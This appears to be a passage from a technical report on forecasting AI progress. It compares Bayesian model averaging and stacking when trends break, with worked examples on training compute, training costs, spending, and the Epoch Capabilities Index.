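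| Prior, as imaginary earlier data | Average $h$ before | Average $h$ after | Chance of no break in the next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 break in 2 quarters | 50% | 7.7% | 45% |
| 2 breaks in 16 quarters | 12.5% | 7.5% | 44% |
| 1 break in 100 quarters | 1% | 1.6% | 83% |
| Breaks are impossible | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The first two priors start far apart and end up almost in the same place, so six years of data do carry information about $h$. The third prior is worth 25 years of data and hardly moves. Someone who holds it should be able to say where those 25 years of evidence come from. (The history of training compute, which includes earlier changes of pace, could add a little real evidence.)

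The objection is much stronger for the size of the next break. One break gives two slopes, which provide only a poor estimate of the spread of the distribution they came from. Even if both slopes are known exactly and the distribution is normal, the 95% confidence interval for its standard deviation runs from 0.45 to 32 times the value calculated from the slopes. The interval narrows to 0.5 to 6.3 times with three regimes and 0.6 to 2.2 times with seven.

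Even with seven regimes, the prior strongly affected the Treasury bill model's estimate of how much persistence varies between regimes. The estimated persistence coefficients all lay between 0.89 and 1.01, with a standard deviation of 0.04, but the shared distribution for new regimes had a standard deviation of 0.44, about 11 times as large. The prior explains most of the gap. In the updating formula it counts as a sum of squared deviations of 1, while the seven estimates' squared deviations from their own average add up to only about 0.01. Over two fifths of the draws from such a distribution would exceed 1, and a coefficient above 1 makes the interest rate explode. Pesaran and colleagues therefore also fitted a version that rules out such values, and its typical error was almost the same. They report that their results were robust to most changes in the priors, but that a much tighter prior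 on the spread between regimes would have forced the regimes to look too much alike.

But leaving breaks out also requires a prior. It sets $h$ to zero, as in the last row of the table, and no amount of later data can change that value. Zero is also hard to defend when the record already contains a break. The analyst can't avoid choosing $h$, but can show how much the forecast depends on it by reporting results for values such as 1.6% and 7.7% a quarter.

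The modeller must also choose where to centre the distribution of new slopes. Pesaran and colleagues' main model centres it on the average of all past regimes, so the next regime is as likely to resemble the 1950s as the 1990s. Bauwens and colleagues also tested a model that centres it on the latest regime. If a trend has recently sped up, a new break will probably slow growth under the first model, while a slowdown and a further acceleration are equally likely under the second.

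Whatever the choice, the allowance for breaks should not be a separate candidate, because stacking would discard it after a period without breaks. The analyst can build the same allowance into every growth curve and then weight the curves with BMA or stacking. Past scores are then used only to weight the shapes of the curves, about which they provide some evidence, and $h$ stays at the value the analyst has chosen and stated.

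## Training compute and spending: trends that changed pace

Training compute has one of the longest records in AI, and its growth has changed pace more than once. Analysts have published extrapolations of this growth since 2018, and some are now old enough to check against what developers later built.

### OpenAI's trend line from 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the training compute of well-known systems that were unusually large for their time. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that popularised deep learning, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017. The best-fitting line, based on only 15 systems, doubled every 3.4 months, or 11.5-fold growth a year. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. An addendum found that compute had doubled only about every two years from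 1959 to 2012.

OpenAI expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that growth would slow in the short term. Extending the line is therefore a test of the curve rather than of OpenAI's judgement. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, put the line at 20,000 petaFLOPS-days when OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020. A petaFLOPS-day is a day's work at $10^{15}$ operations a second, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations. After another $t$ months, the line therefore reaches

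$$C(t) = 1.7 \times 10^{24} \times 2^{t/3.4}$$

operations. The table compares it with GPT-3 and with later estimates by Epoch AI. The last row is xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI still listed in September 2026 as the largest known training run.

| System | Trend from 2018 | Estimated compute | Trend too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 5.5 |
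| GPT-4, March 2023 | $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | 80 |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | $9.6 \times 10^{27}$ | $5 \times 10^{25}$ | 190 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | $4.7 \times 10^{29}$ | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 940 |

A one-year test would barely have distinguished 11.5-fold annual growth from fivefold. The two differ by a factor of 2.3 after one year, within the error that OpenAI allowed for in a single estimate, but by a factor of about 340 after seven years.

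### Forecasts from the middle of 2020

Leave-future-out validation (LFO) would have refitted the line as new systems appeared, so it is fairer to ask what a forecaster could have done later. By mid-2020 the record was confusing. GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had nearly three years earlier, and one analyst, Alex Lyzhov, concluded that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years. Several growth rates were defensible at that point. Each row below starts from GPT-3's actual compute and extends one of them to July 2025, when Grok 4 came out:

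| Growth rate | Fold increase per year | Error for July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 line | 11.5 | 170 times too high |
| Frontier systems, 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9 | 12 times too high |
| AlexNet to GPT-3, end to end | 5.7 | 5 times too high |
| Notable systems, 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2 | 4 times too low |
| A two-year doubling time, as after 2017 | 1.4 | 270 times too low |

The second and fourth rates come from Epoch AI, which calculated them in 2024 using only systems released before GPT-3. The forecast that reacted most strongly to the latest data is the worst. A method that switched quickly to the apparent new trend after 2017 would have extrapolated a pause as a lasting slowdown and done worse than one that kept the old slope.

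The average of the five central forecasts, taken on a logarithmic scale, is too high by a factor of only 1.5. This is partly luck, because a different list of growth rates would have changed the average. The small error also illustrates the case for equal weights, since nobody in 2020 had enough folds to tell which of these rates to trust.

### Three eras

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, assembled a much larger data set of 123 milestone systems, published between 1952 and 2022. Their main results were:

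| Period | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| 2010–2022, regular-scale systems | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| Late 2015–2022, large-scale systems | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

The first break, around 2010, is a change of slope. The later doubling time is nearly the same if the new era starts in 2012 instead. The second break came in late 2015, when large companies began to train systems, starting with AlphaGo, that used about a hundred times as much compute as the general trend. It did not change the slope of the general trend, as the compute used to train regular-scale systems kept doubling every five to six months.

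Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale systems by eye, then found a numerical threshold that reproduced their choice. They say they are not confident in the distinction. Lower thresholds, which included more systems, lengthened the doubling time for large-scale systems only from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

They also tried treating all systems as one trend, split at AlphaZero in December 2017. Compute doubled every 3.7 months before the split and every 4.5 months after it, but a single line fitted to the whole period gives a doubling time of 5.7 months. The single line is slower than both parts because the second part starts at about one-twentieth of the compute where the first ends. In this sample, the change around 2018 looks more like a drop in level than a change of slope. A candidate curve that allows only changes of slope would misdescribe it and would probably forecast too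 little growth.

### Which systems count as the frontier

The growth rate also depends on which systems an analyst counts. Epoch AI repeated the analysis in May 2024 with about three times as many estimates, and reported these rates:

| Systems counted | Period | Fold increase per year |
|---|---|---|
| All notable systems | 2010–2024 | 4.1 |
| Top ten by compute when released | 2010–2024 | 5.3 |
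| Top ten, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018–2024 | 4.2 |
| Top ten, with them | 2018–2024 | 3.3 |
| Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5 |
| Top ten language models | Mid-2020 to 2024 | 5.0 |

Growth rates of 3.3-fold and 5.3-fold a year give forecasts that differ by a factor of 11 after five years. The number of systems counted as "top" matters much less. Epoch AI tried every number from 5 to 20 and got growth rates between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold a year for 2010–2024.

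The two AlphaGo systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, have so much influence because they used far more training compute than any other system in 2017. They steepen the trend line before their release and flatten it afterwards. Sevilla and colleagues counted seven record-setting systems from 2016 to 2022 with the two included and nine without them, because some later systems set records only if AlphaGo Zero is excluded. The language-model figure has a different explanation. Language models started well below the frontier and caught up around 2020, so their growth until then was partly a change in what the largest developers chose to build.

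Epoch AI's newest estimate is close to the middle of the table. *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts growth for the top five language models at fivefold a year since 2020, a doubling time of 5.2 months. An earlier version of the estimate had a 90% interval of four- to sixfold.

### Two measures of fit that disagree

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis also compared types of curve, using one measure related to Bayesian model averaging (BMA) and another related to stacking. The first was the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

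$$\text{BIC} = k \log n - 2 \log \hat{L}$$

Here $k$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of systems and $\hat{L}$ is the probability of the data under the best-fitting parameters. A lower BIC is better. Half the difference between two curves' BICs approximates the difference between their log marginal likelihoods. The second measure was the average squared error in tenfold cross-validation, which holds out a tenth of the systems at a time.

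| Systems | Measure | Straight line | Change of slope | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten, with AlphaGo systems | BIC | 239.3 | 201.4 | 195.1 |
| | Held-out error | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Top ten, without them | BIC | 222.4 | 201.5 | 203.2 |
| | Held-out error | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Google DeepMind's top systems | BIC | 186.2 | 160.1 | 152.5 |
| | Held-out error | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.50 |

With the two AlphaGo systems included, these BICs give the curve with a jump a BMA weight of about 96%. Without those systems, the curve with a change of slope has the largest weight, 70%, and the odds against the straight line are still about 35,000 to one. Yet the held-out errors of all three curves are within 6% of each other when those systems are excluded.

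For Google DeepMind, the two measures favor different models. The BICs give odds of about 20 million to one for a jump over a straight line, but the straight line had the lowest held-out error, so Epoch AI kept it. One likely cause of the conflict is that a break leaves fewer systems on each side to determine the slope. Another is that Epoch AI chose each break's date to minimize the BIC, which makes curves with breaks look better than they would with dates fixed in advance.

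Most of these fits include systems released after the ones they predict, however, so the held-out errors share the weakness of leave-one-out validation (LOO).

Neither weighting method can choose between the samples themselves. A marginal likelihood is the probability of one particular data set, so the value for all notable systems cannot be compared with the value for the top ten. Stacking can still compare curves fitted to different samples if the analyst first picks one quantity to forecast, such as the largest known training run a year later, and scores every curve on it.

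Even this target is hard to measure, because developers often keep training compute secret. Fivefold annual growth from July 2025 to September 2026 implies a run more than six times as large as Grok 4, but no run that large had entered the public record. Growth may have slowed, or companies may have trained larger models without disclosing the compute used. An analyst can allow for this by treating the largest known run as a lower bound and scoring each curve on the probability it gave to values at least that high. This score penalises only forecasts that were too low, so it cannot detect a slowdown.

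### The cost of training

Spending is harder to hide, at least for companies that raise money from outside investors. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of training 41 systems that were in the top ten by compute when released. They counted energy and the value the hardware lost during the final training run. This cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The most expensive run was GPT-4's, at $40 million, although the hardware OpenAI used for it cost about $800 million to buy. Extending the trend put the cost of a run at about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

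In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training costs were growing 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the same extrapolation from GPT-4 gives nearly $5 billion by the start of 2027. The samples differ, so the higher rate does not establish that cost growth accelerated. When Cottier and colleagues left out systems trained on Google's own chips, whose prices they had to estimate, their rate rose to about 3-fold a year.

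Final training runs are also only part of what developers spend. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. One Anthropic and Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, has capital costs of $35 billion.

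Spending across the whole industry has grown more slowly and has already changed pace once. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over roughly the same period, performance per dollar improved by 49% a year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 suggests that spending on chips has grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year since 2024. In 2023 performance per dollar barely changed, so spending must have grown nearly as fast as computing power.

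The leading developers' compute has grown faster than the industry's because they have used a rising share of its chips. Epoch AI estimated that the five best-resourced developers together still used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share was 40%, it could grow by at most a factor of 2.5. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the total supply.

### Budgets as a limit on the curve

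Lohn and Musser used the cost of compute to argue against the 2018 trend. They priced a petaFLOPS-day at about $450, the cost of renting Google's chips at full efficiency. The trend line reached a million petaFLOPS-days per training run at the end of 2021, which would cost $450 million. They calculated that, if the trend continued, a single run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, a year of the Apollo programme at today's scale ($450 billion) by October 2024, and the entire US economy by June 2026.

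Falling prices make little difference. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. The reason is simple arithmetic. If a run now costs $C_0$, its cost doubles every $D$ months and no one can spend more than $B$, the trend must end within

$$D \log_2 \frac{B}{C_0}$$

months. With $D = 3.4$, an error of a factor of ten in the budget moves the date by only 11 months. Lohn and Musser also counted chips, and found that by the end of 2025 one run would need every accelerator in every data centre for three years.

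A forecaster could have made this argument at the start. OpenAI wrote in its post that the largest runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars, and that absolute limits were far away because the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. But spending would grow from $5 million to $1 trillion in fewer than 18 doublings, or about five years at 3.4 months each. Two months after OpenAI published the post, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) questioned how long such growth could last.

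Neither BMA nor stacking would have found the limit in the record. Compare two candidates, one that follows the 2018 line forever and one that follows it until a run would exceed the largest budget anyone will pay. Nobody knows this budget exactly, so let it have a median of $10 billion, with a standard deviation of a factor of about three. With Lohn and Musser's prices, the chance that the budget covers the trend is:

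| Date | Cost of a run on the trend | Chance that the budget covers it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $9.4 million | Over 99.99% |
| End of 2021 | $450 million | 99.6% |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | 82% |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | 40% |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | 0.05% |

The two candidates assign practically the same density to every observation up to 2020, so neither method can distinguish between them, though their forecasts for 2024 are completely different. The limit has to be included in every candidate before the weighting starts, as with the Treasury bill model's allowance for new breaks. CNAS, a Washington think tank, similarly published a projection of training compute that accounts for cost and hardware constraints.

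Knowing that a limit rules out a trend is not enough to predict what will replace it. Lohn and Musser were right that training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, and they thought the slowdown might already have begun. They also expected progress to depend more on efficiency and less on scale. Yet the compute used in the largest known training run still grew more than fourfold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

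The same arithmetic puts a looser limit on the current trend. If the cost of the largest run grows 3.5-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million, it passes $450 billion in the second half of 2030. If it grows 2.4-fold a year, it passes that level in late 2033. These dates are less certain than Lohn and Musser's because, with slower growth, a tenfold error in the budget moves the date by about two years instead of 11 months. Other limits may come sooner. Epoch AI finds that training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year and argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. The largest runs will reach that length around 2027. If they then stopped lengthening and nothing made up for it, growth in compute would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

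### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Spending could also slow long before it reaches any absolute limit if investors lose confidence. The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026 (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). Reuters partly attributed a sharp drop on 5 November to worries about financing and the returns on AI spending (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026).

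This may be a structural break in spending, but share prices alone do not establish one. Similar doubts in late 2024 did not stop the growth of compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes headlines from that time reporting that scaling was dead, which the disappointing release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm. Grok 4 came out five months later, trained with about as much compute as would be expected if compute had grown four- to fivefold a year since GPT-3. OpenAI's 2018 post also found that earlier booms and busts in AI had little effect on training compute. That history is weak evidence about the present, though, because training runs in those decades did not need tens of billions of dollars from investors.

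Better evidence would come from quarterly chip sales, the capital spending of the largest cloud companies and the number of data centres under construction. It would take several quarters below the old trend to show a break. Epoch AI's latest figures cover the quarter that ended in September, before most of the decline. Contracts and construction times will also delay any effect. OpenAI has already committed its spending for 2026, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so projects that started before the decline may keep spending high well into 2028.

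Suppose spending on chips, after growing 1.7-fold a year, stops growing in the last quarter of 2026. It would be 12% below trend after one quarter, 23% after two and 33% after three. If quarterly figures normally vary by about 15% around the trend, the third shortfall would be clear evidence of a break, and the figure would arrive in the summer of 2027. The normal variation may be larger, since Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips, measured in computing power, doubled in a single quarter of 2026.

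Weights based on annual folds would respond much later. Take two candidates, one in which annual spending grows 1.7-fold a year and one in which it stays flat, each with an error of about 20%. Let the first have been right in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and the second from 2027 onwards. With equal prior probabilities, the weight on flat spending is then:

| Latest full year scored | Available in early | BMA | Stacking |
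|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2027 | Under 0.01% | 0% |
| 2027 | 2028 | 0.1% | 23% |
| 2028 | 2029 | 3% | 39% |
| 2029 | 2030 | 50% | 50% |

The stacking weights start to shift more than a year after the break, and BMA doesn't give the two candidates equal weight until 2030. Two-year forecasts would delay the first response by another year. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several leading indicators in real time, with monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends. For spending, an analyst could follow this advice by keeping annual folds for the long-run weights and using the quarterly figures to decide when to change the candidates.

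## Epoch AI's test of eight growth curves

Compute and spending are inputs to AI development, and a change in their growth may not affect what models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead tracks ability, using benchmark results. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight growth curves to the ECI and three similar measures, and compared how well each curve predicted later models. Each fit used only earlier releases, so this was a form of leave-future-out validation (LFO).

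### How the index works

Most benchmarks are informative for only a few years. Early models all score close to 0% and later ones close to 100%, and in neither case do the scores separate one model from another. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks of different difficulty. It assumes that the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

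Here $C_m$ is the model's capability (its ECI) and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model should go from 39% to 59% as its ECI rises from 140 to 150. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it should go from 25% to 72%.

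A single Bayesian fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare those benchmarks, because if the same models do well on one and badly on another, the second is harder. The index includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Its scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was new.

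The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which fitted a simpler version by least squares to 1,324 scores of 179 models. Neither version uses release dates or training compute, so the fit doesn't force progress to follow a straight line. But the size of a point depends on the assumed S-shape. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% in place of the S-shape, and it fitted about equally well. Another shape could stretch one part of the scale relative to the rest, changing how much a trend appears to bend.

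### The eight curves and the scoring

Epoch AI ran the comparison on four measures. One was the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5. Another was the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The third was an index built in a similar way from the questions in several mathematics benchmarks, and the last was an index from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. In the table, $t$ is the number of years since the first observation:

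| Curve | Formula | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a + bt$ | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for all others | Constant for each kind, with a possible jump between them |
| Bent line | One line, or two joined at a break | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c \ln t)$ | Speeds up slowly |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Speeds up steadily |
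| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$ | Speeds up, since $p$ is above 1 |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Speeds up in proportion to progress so far |
| Hyperbola | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Reaches infinity at time $t_0$ |

None of these curves levels off, so the comparison could not have favoured a plateau like the one Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data.

Epoch AI scored the curves using an expanding window, fitting each one to the data up to a cutoff and then repeating the fit with later cutoffs. The first cutoff was January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML V2. Each curve's score was its root mean square error over the six months after each cutoff, averaged over all cutoffs.

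Epoch AI chose six months as the main horizon in advance, so it could not pick whichever horizon suited a favoured curve. It also calculated errors for the next observation alone and for periods of 3, 9 and 12 months. Because the choice of models can change a trend, it prepared the data in four ways. One version used only models that set a record on release, and another used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily series, so that a burst of releases would not count for more than a quiet period. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

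Epoch AI checked how firm each ranking was by dropping one observation at a time, or a tenth of a daily series, and comparing the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of the reruns joined a set of best performers. Epoch describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal test.

The reasoning split did best on the ECI, the time horizon and mathematics. Reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. Several of the accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI does not give a precise growth rate.

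On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such a restricted setting. If so, the acceleration may be limited to the skills that developers work on. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real break.

### When the trend broke

Estimates of the break's date depend on the shape of the curve. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the 17 models that set ECI records between December 2021 and December 2025. The best-fitting date for the bend was 8 April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, an increase Epoch AI rounds to 90%. Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024. More recently, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, with the reasoning line beginning in September 2024.

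| Curve and data | Break | Slower rate, points a year | Faster rate, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bent line, models from 2023 to late 2025 | April 2024 | About 8 | About 16 |
| Bent line, models from December 2021 to December 2025 | 8 April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| Two separate lines, models from March 2023 to June 2026 | September 2024 | 6 | 14 |

(The first row converts the paper's own units, 0.352 and 0.689 a year, at about 24 ECI points to the unit.)

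For the December 2025 data, Epoch AI gives a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of a bent line over a straight one. With equal prior probabilities, Bayesian model averaging (BMA) would give the bent line a weight of about 85%. A Bayes factor of 5.7 is moderate evidence, and it is based on fewer than 25 observations, the minimum for a bent line under the five-per-parameter standard. The 90% interval for the date of the bend runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ending more than three weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview.

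The shape of the curve may explain the early date, which would otherwise seem to rule out reasoning models as the cause. The two halves of a bent line have to meet, so if progress jumped in September 2024 and then followed a steeper path, a bent line could only reach the higher level by steepening before September. The two lines that Epoch AI fitted later are 4.7 points apart on 12 September 2024 and cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards. A jump in September could therefore produce an estimated bend in the spring.

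Progress may also have sped up before reasoning models arrived. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the record among non-reasoning models rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points over the next year, up to GPT-4.5. GPT-4's score has a 90% interval about nine points wide, so the slow first year is uncertain, but the second year is hard to reconcile with a steady rise at the average rate of 6 points a year. Epoch AI says that the division between reasoning and non-reasoning models isn't clean. Developers also began to use more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and more computation per answer within the same few months.

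The tests changed at about the same time. More than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list came out in April 2024 or later, and many of those cover coding, mathematics or long tasks on a computer. If models improved faster at those skills than at the ones in older tests, the index would rise faster even without a general acceleration. The mathematics index and the time horizon focus on similar skills, so they are only partly independent evidence.

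Revisions to the data had less effect on the date of the break. Epoch AI's December 2025 data list Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132.3, dated May 2024. Its later data list the May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. Refitting the bent line with the high score moved to September shifts the break only to about mid-May 2024.

To test how often a method like this raises a false alarm, Ho and colleagues simulated records with no acceleration and looked for a break after which growth at least doubled. On average, they found one 38% of the time. Even if the method caught every real doubling, a positive result would raise the odds of a real doubling from even to only 2.6 to 1. The acceleration in the real data was 1.95-fold, just under their threshold. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study, alongside other evidence.

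### A forecast made just before the break

Ho and colleagues also made a forecast by fitting a straight line to the record-setting models up to September or October 2024 (the paper gives both dates) and extending it for a year. The forecast was slightly too low. Every model that set a record after the cutoff was a reasoning model, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they added the sparser data from before 2023, the line was flatter and the error was larger.

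Epoch AI deliberately chose a cutoff close to the worst possible date, so this single fold is weak evidence of how straight lines usually perform. It still shows roughly how fast such an error can grow, since the paper's growth rates before and after the break differ by 0.34 units (about 8 ECI points) a year.

A line fitted through both regimes predicted the following year better. Using the full record, Ho and colleagues estimated growth of 0.55 units a year, or about 13 ECI points. At that rate, the top score would have risen by 14 or 15 points between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and mid-September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts September's leader, GPT-6 Astra, at 166, a rise of 16 points.

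### From a ranking to weights

The April 2026 comparison ranks point forecasts, and a ranking does not determine weights. Suppose two curves have typical errors of 2.0 and 2.2 points, with normally distributed errors of matching width. The better curve then gains about 0.1 in log score per forecast over the other. BMA would favour it by 2.6 to 1 after 10 independent forecasts and by 45 to 1 after 40. Stacking weights would also depend on whether the two curves make large errors on the same forecasts, which average errors do not show.

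Only three non-overlapping six-month windows fit between June 2024 and mid-April 2026, so the test has few independent forecasts. Each window includes every result within six months of the cutoff, so a typical forecast reaches only about three months ahead. Over three months, growth rates of 14 and 6 points a year lead to scores 2 points apart. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for recent leading models extend 2 or 3 points on either side of the score.

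Someone who fell back on equal weights would have to average the eight curves' predictive distributions rather than their point forecasts. The hyperbola's forecast becomes infinite at a finite date, so an average of the point forecasts would become infinite then too. Averaging the distributions would give the hyperbola's outcome one eighth of the probability, which forecasters could at least debate.

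### Hindsight in the winning curve

Seven of the eight curves can make a prediction from a date alone. The reasoning split also requires a forecaster to know whether the next model will be a reasoning model. In June 2024, when the first ECI fold begins, OpenAI had not released a reasoning model, so a forecaster had no reason to divide the data this way. Epoch AI did not introduce the ECI until October 2025. By the time of the comparison, the break was clear, and the analysts could split the data where it had occurred.

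There is a practical problem as well. In folds that end before September 2024, the reasoning line has no data to fit. With one reasoning model, its slope is still undetermined. Among ECI record-setters, a second reasoning model arrived only with o1 on 17 December 2024. For the time horizon, whose folds begin in January 2024, the gap is longer. Epoch AI does not say how it scored the split in these folds, and the possible answers have different implications:

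- If it skipped them, the split avoided the hardest forecasts, and its average error covers a different period from those of the other curves.
- If it used the non-reasoning line for every prediction, the split was simply a straight line in those folds and must have earned its lead later.
- If it estimated the reasoning line from later models, the test used information from the future.

The scores in the early folds also depend on later information, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive. This can change a fold's record, as the two dates for Gemini 1.5 Pro's high score illustrate. In a fold ending in June 2024, the record would be 132 points with the first date and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 with the second.

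A rough check with the September 2026 scores shows what the split could have offered once it was usable. It compares one straight line through all record-setting models since GPT-4 with a line through the record-setting reasoning models alone. Each line uses only models released up to the date in the first column:

| Fitted up to | Models predicted | Typical error, one line | Typical error, reasoning line |
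|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o3-pro | 6.7 points, too low | 4.8 points, too high |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra | 2.6 points, too low | 1.7 points, too low |

In December 2024, the reasoning line passed through only two models, o1-mini and o1, and implied growth of 23 points a year. It was still more accurate than the single line, but a simple average of the two forecasts had a typical error of only 1.3 points, because one was too high and the other too low. A forecaster couldn't have relied on the errors cancelling so closely, but one who suspected a break and had only two models from the new regime had good reason to give both lines some weight.

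The second row is a fairer test because Epoch AI had published its list of curves before any of the three models came out. The reasoning line did better again, though by less than a point. By March 2026, 11 of the 16 record-setting models since GPT-4 were reasoning models, so the single line had mostly caught up, with implied growth of 13.2 points a year against the reasoning line's 13.4. Choosing between those two curves mattered a lot in 2024 but now makes little difference to forecasts. Both lines differ more from the curves that keep accelerating, and the comparison's six-month windows were too short to test that difference properly.

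## A worked calculation: two growth rates before and after reasoning models

The trends Epoch AI fitted to reasoning and non-reasoning models can serve as two simple extrapolation models. Both growth rates are fixed, so BMA and stacking weight the same forecasts. The record is also short enough to check with a calculator.

### Seven scores and two models

Epoch AI's trend for non-reasoning models rises by 6 ECI points a year, and its trend for reasoning models by 14. The slow model therefore predicts that the best score will rise by 3 points in the next half-year, and the fast model predicts 7. Both start from the latest best score and have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for reasoning models in January 2026 is 6.7 points wide, which implies about the same standard deviation. Its interval for non-reasoning models in September 2024 is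 wider and implies a standard deviation of about 3.

The data are the best scores of all models released by 1 July and 1 January, from July 2023 to July 2026. If the score rises by $d$ points, the log score of the fast model minus that of the slow model is

$$\frac{(d-3)^2 - (d-7)^2}{2 \times 2^2} = \frac{8d - 40}{8} = d - 5$$

The fast model therefore wins whenever the gain is above 5 points, halfway between the two predictions. The best score in July 2023 was GPT-4's 126.19. The rest of the calculation is:

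| Date | Best model | ECI | Gain $d$ | $d-5$ | Running total | BMA weight, fast | Stacking weight, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | GPT-4 | 126.19 | 0.00 | −5.00 | −5.00 | 0.7% | 0% |
| July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.00 | 3.81 | −1.19 | −6.19 | 0.2% | 0% |
| January 2025 | o1 | 142.67 | 12.67 | 7.67 | 1.48 | 81% | 39% |
| July 2025 | o3-pro | 147.51 | 4.84 | −0.16 | 1.32 | 79% | 37% |
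| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 7.56 | 2.56 | 3.88 | 98% | 54% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 7.41 | 2.41 | 6.29 | 99.8% | 65% |

The first gain is zero because GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Epoch AI notes that the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months.

For BMA with equal prior probabilities, the running total is the log odds of the fast model. In July 2024 the odds are $e^{-6.19} = 0.00205$, which gives the fast model a weight of $0.00205/1.00205$, or 0.2%. In January 2025 they are $e^{1.48} = 4.4$, which gives it a weight of $4.4/5.4$, or 81%.

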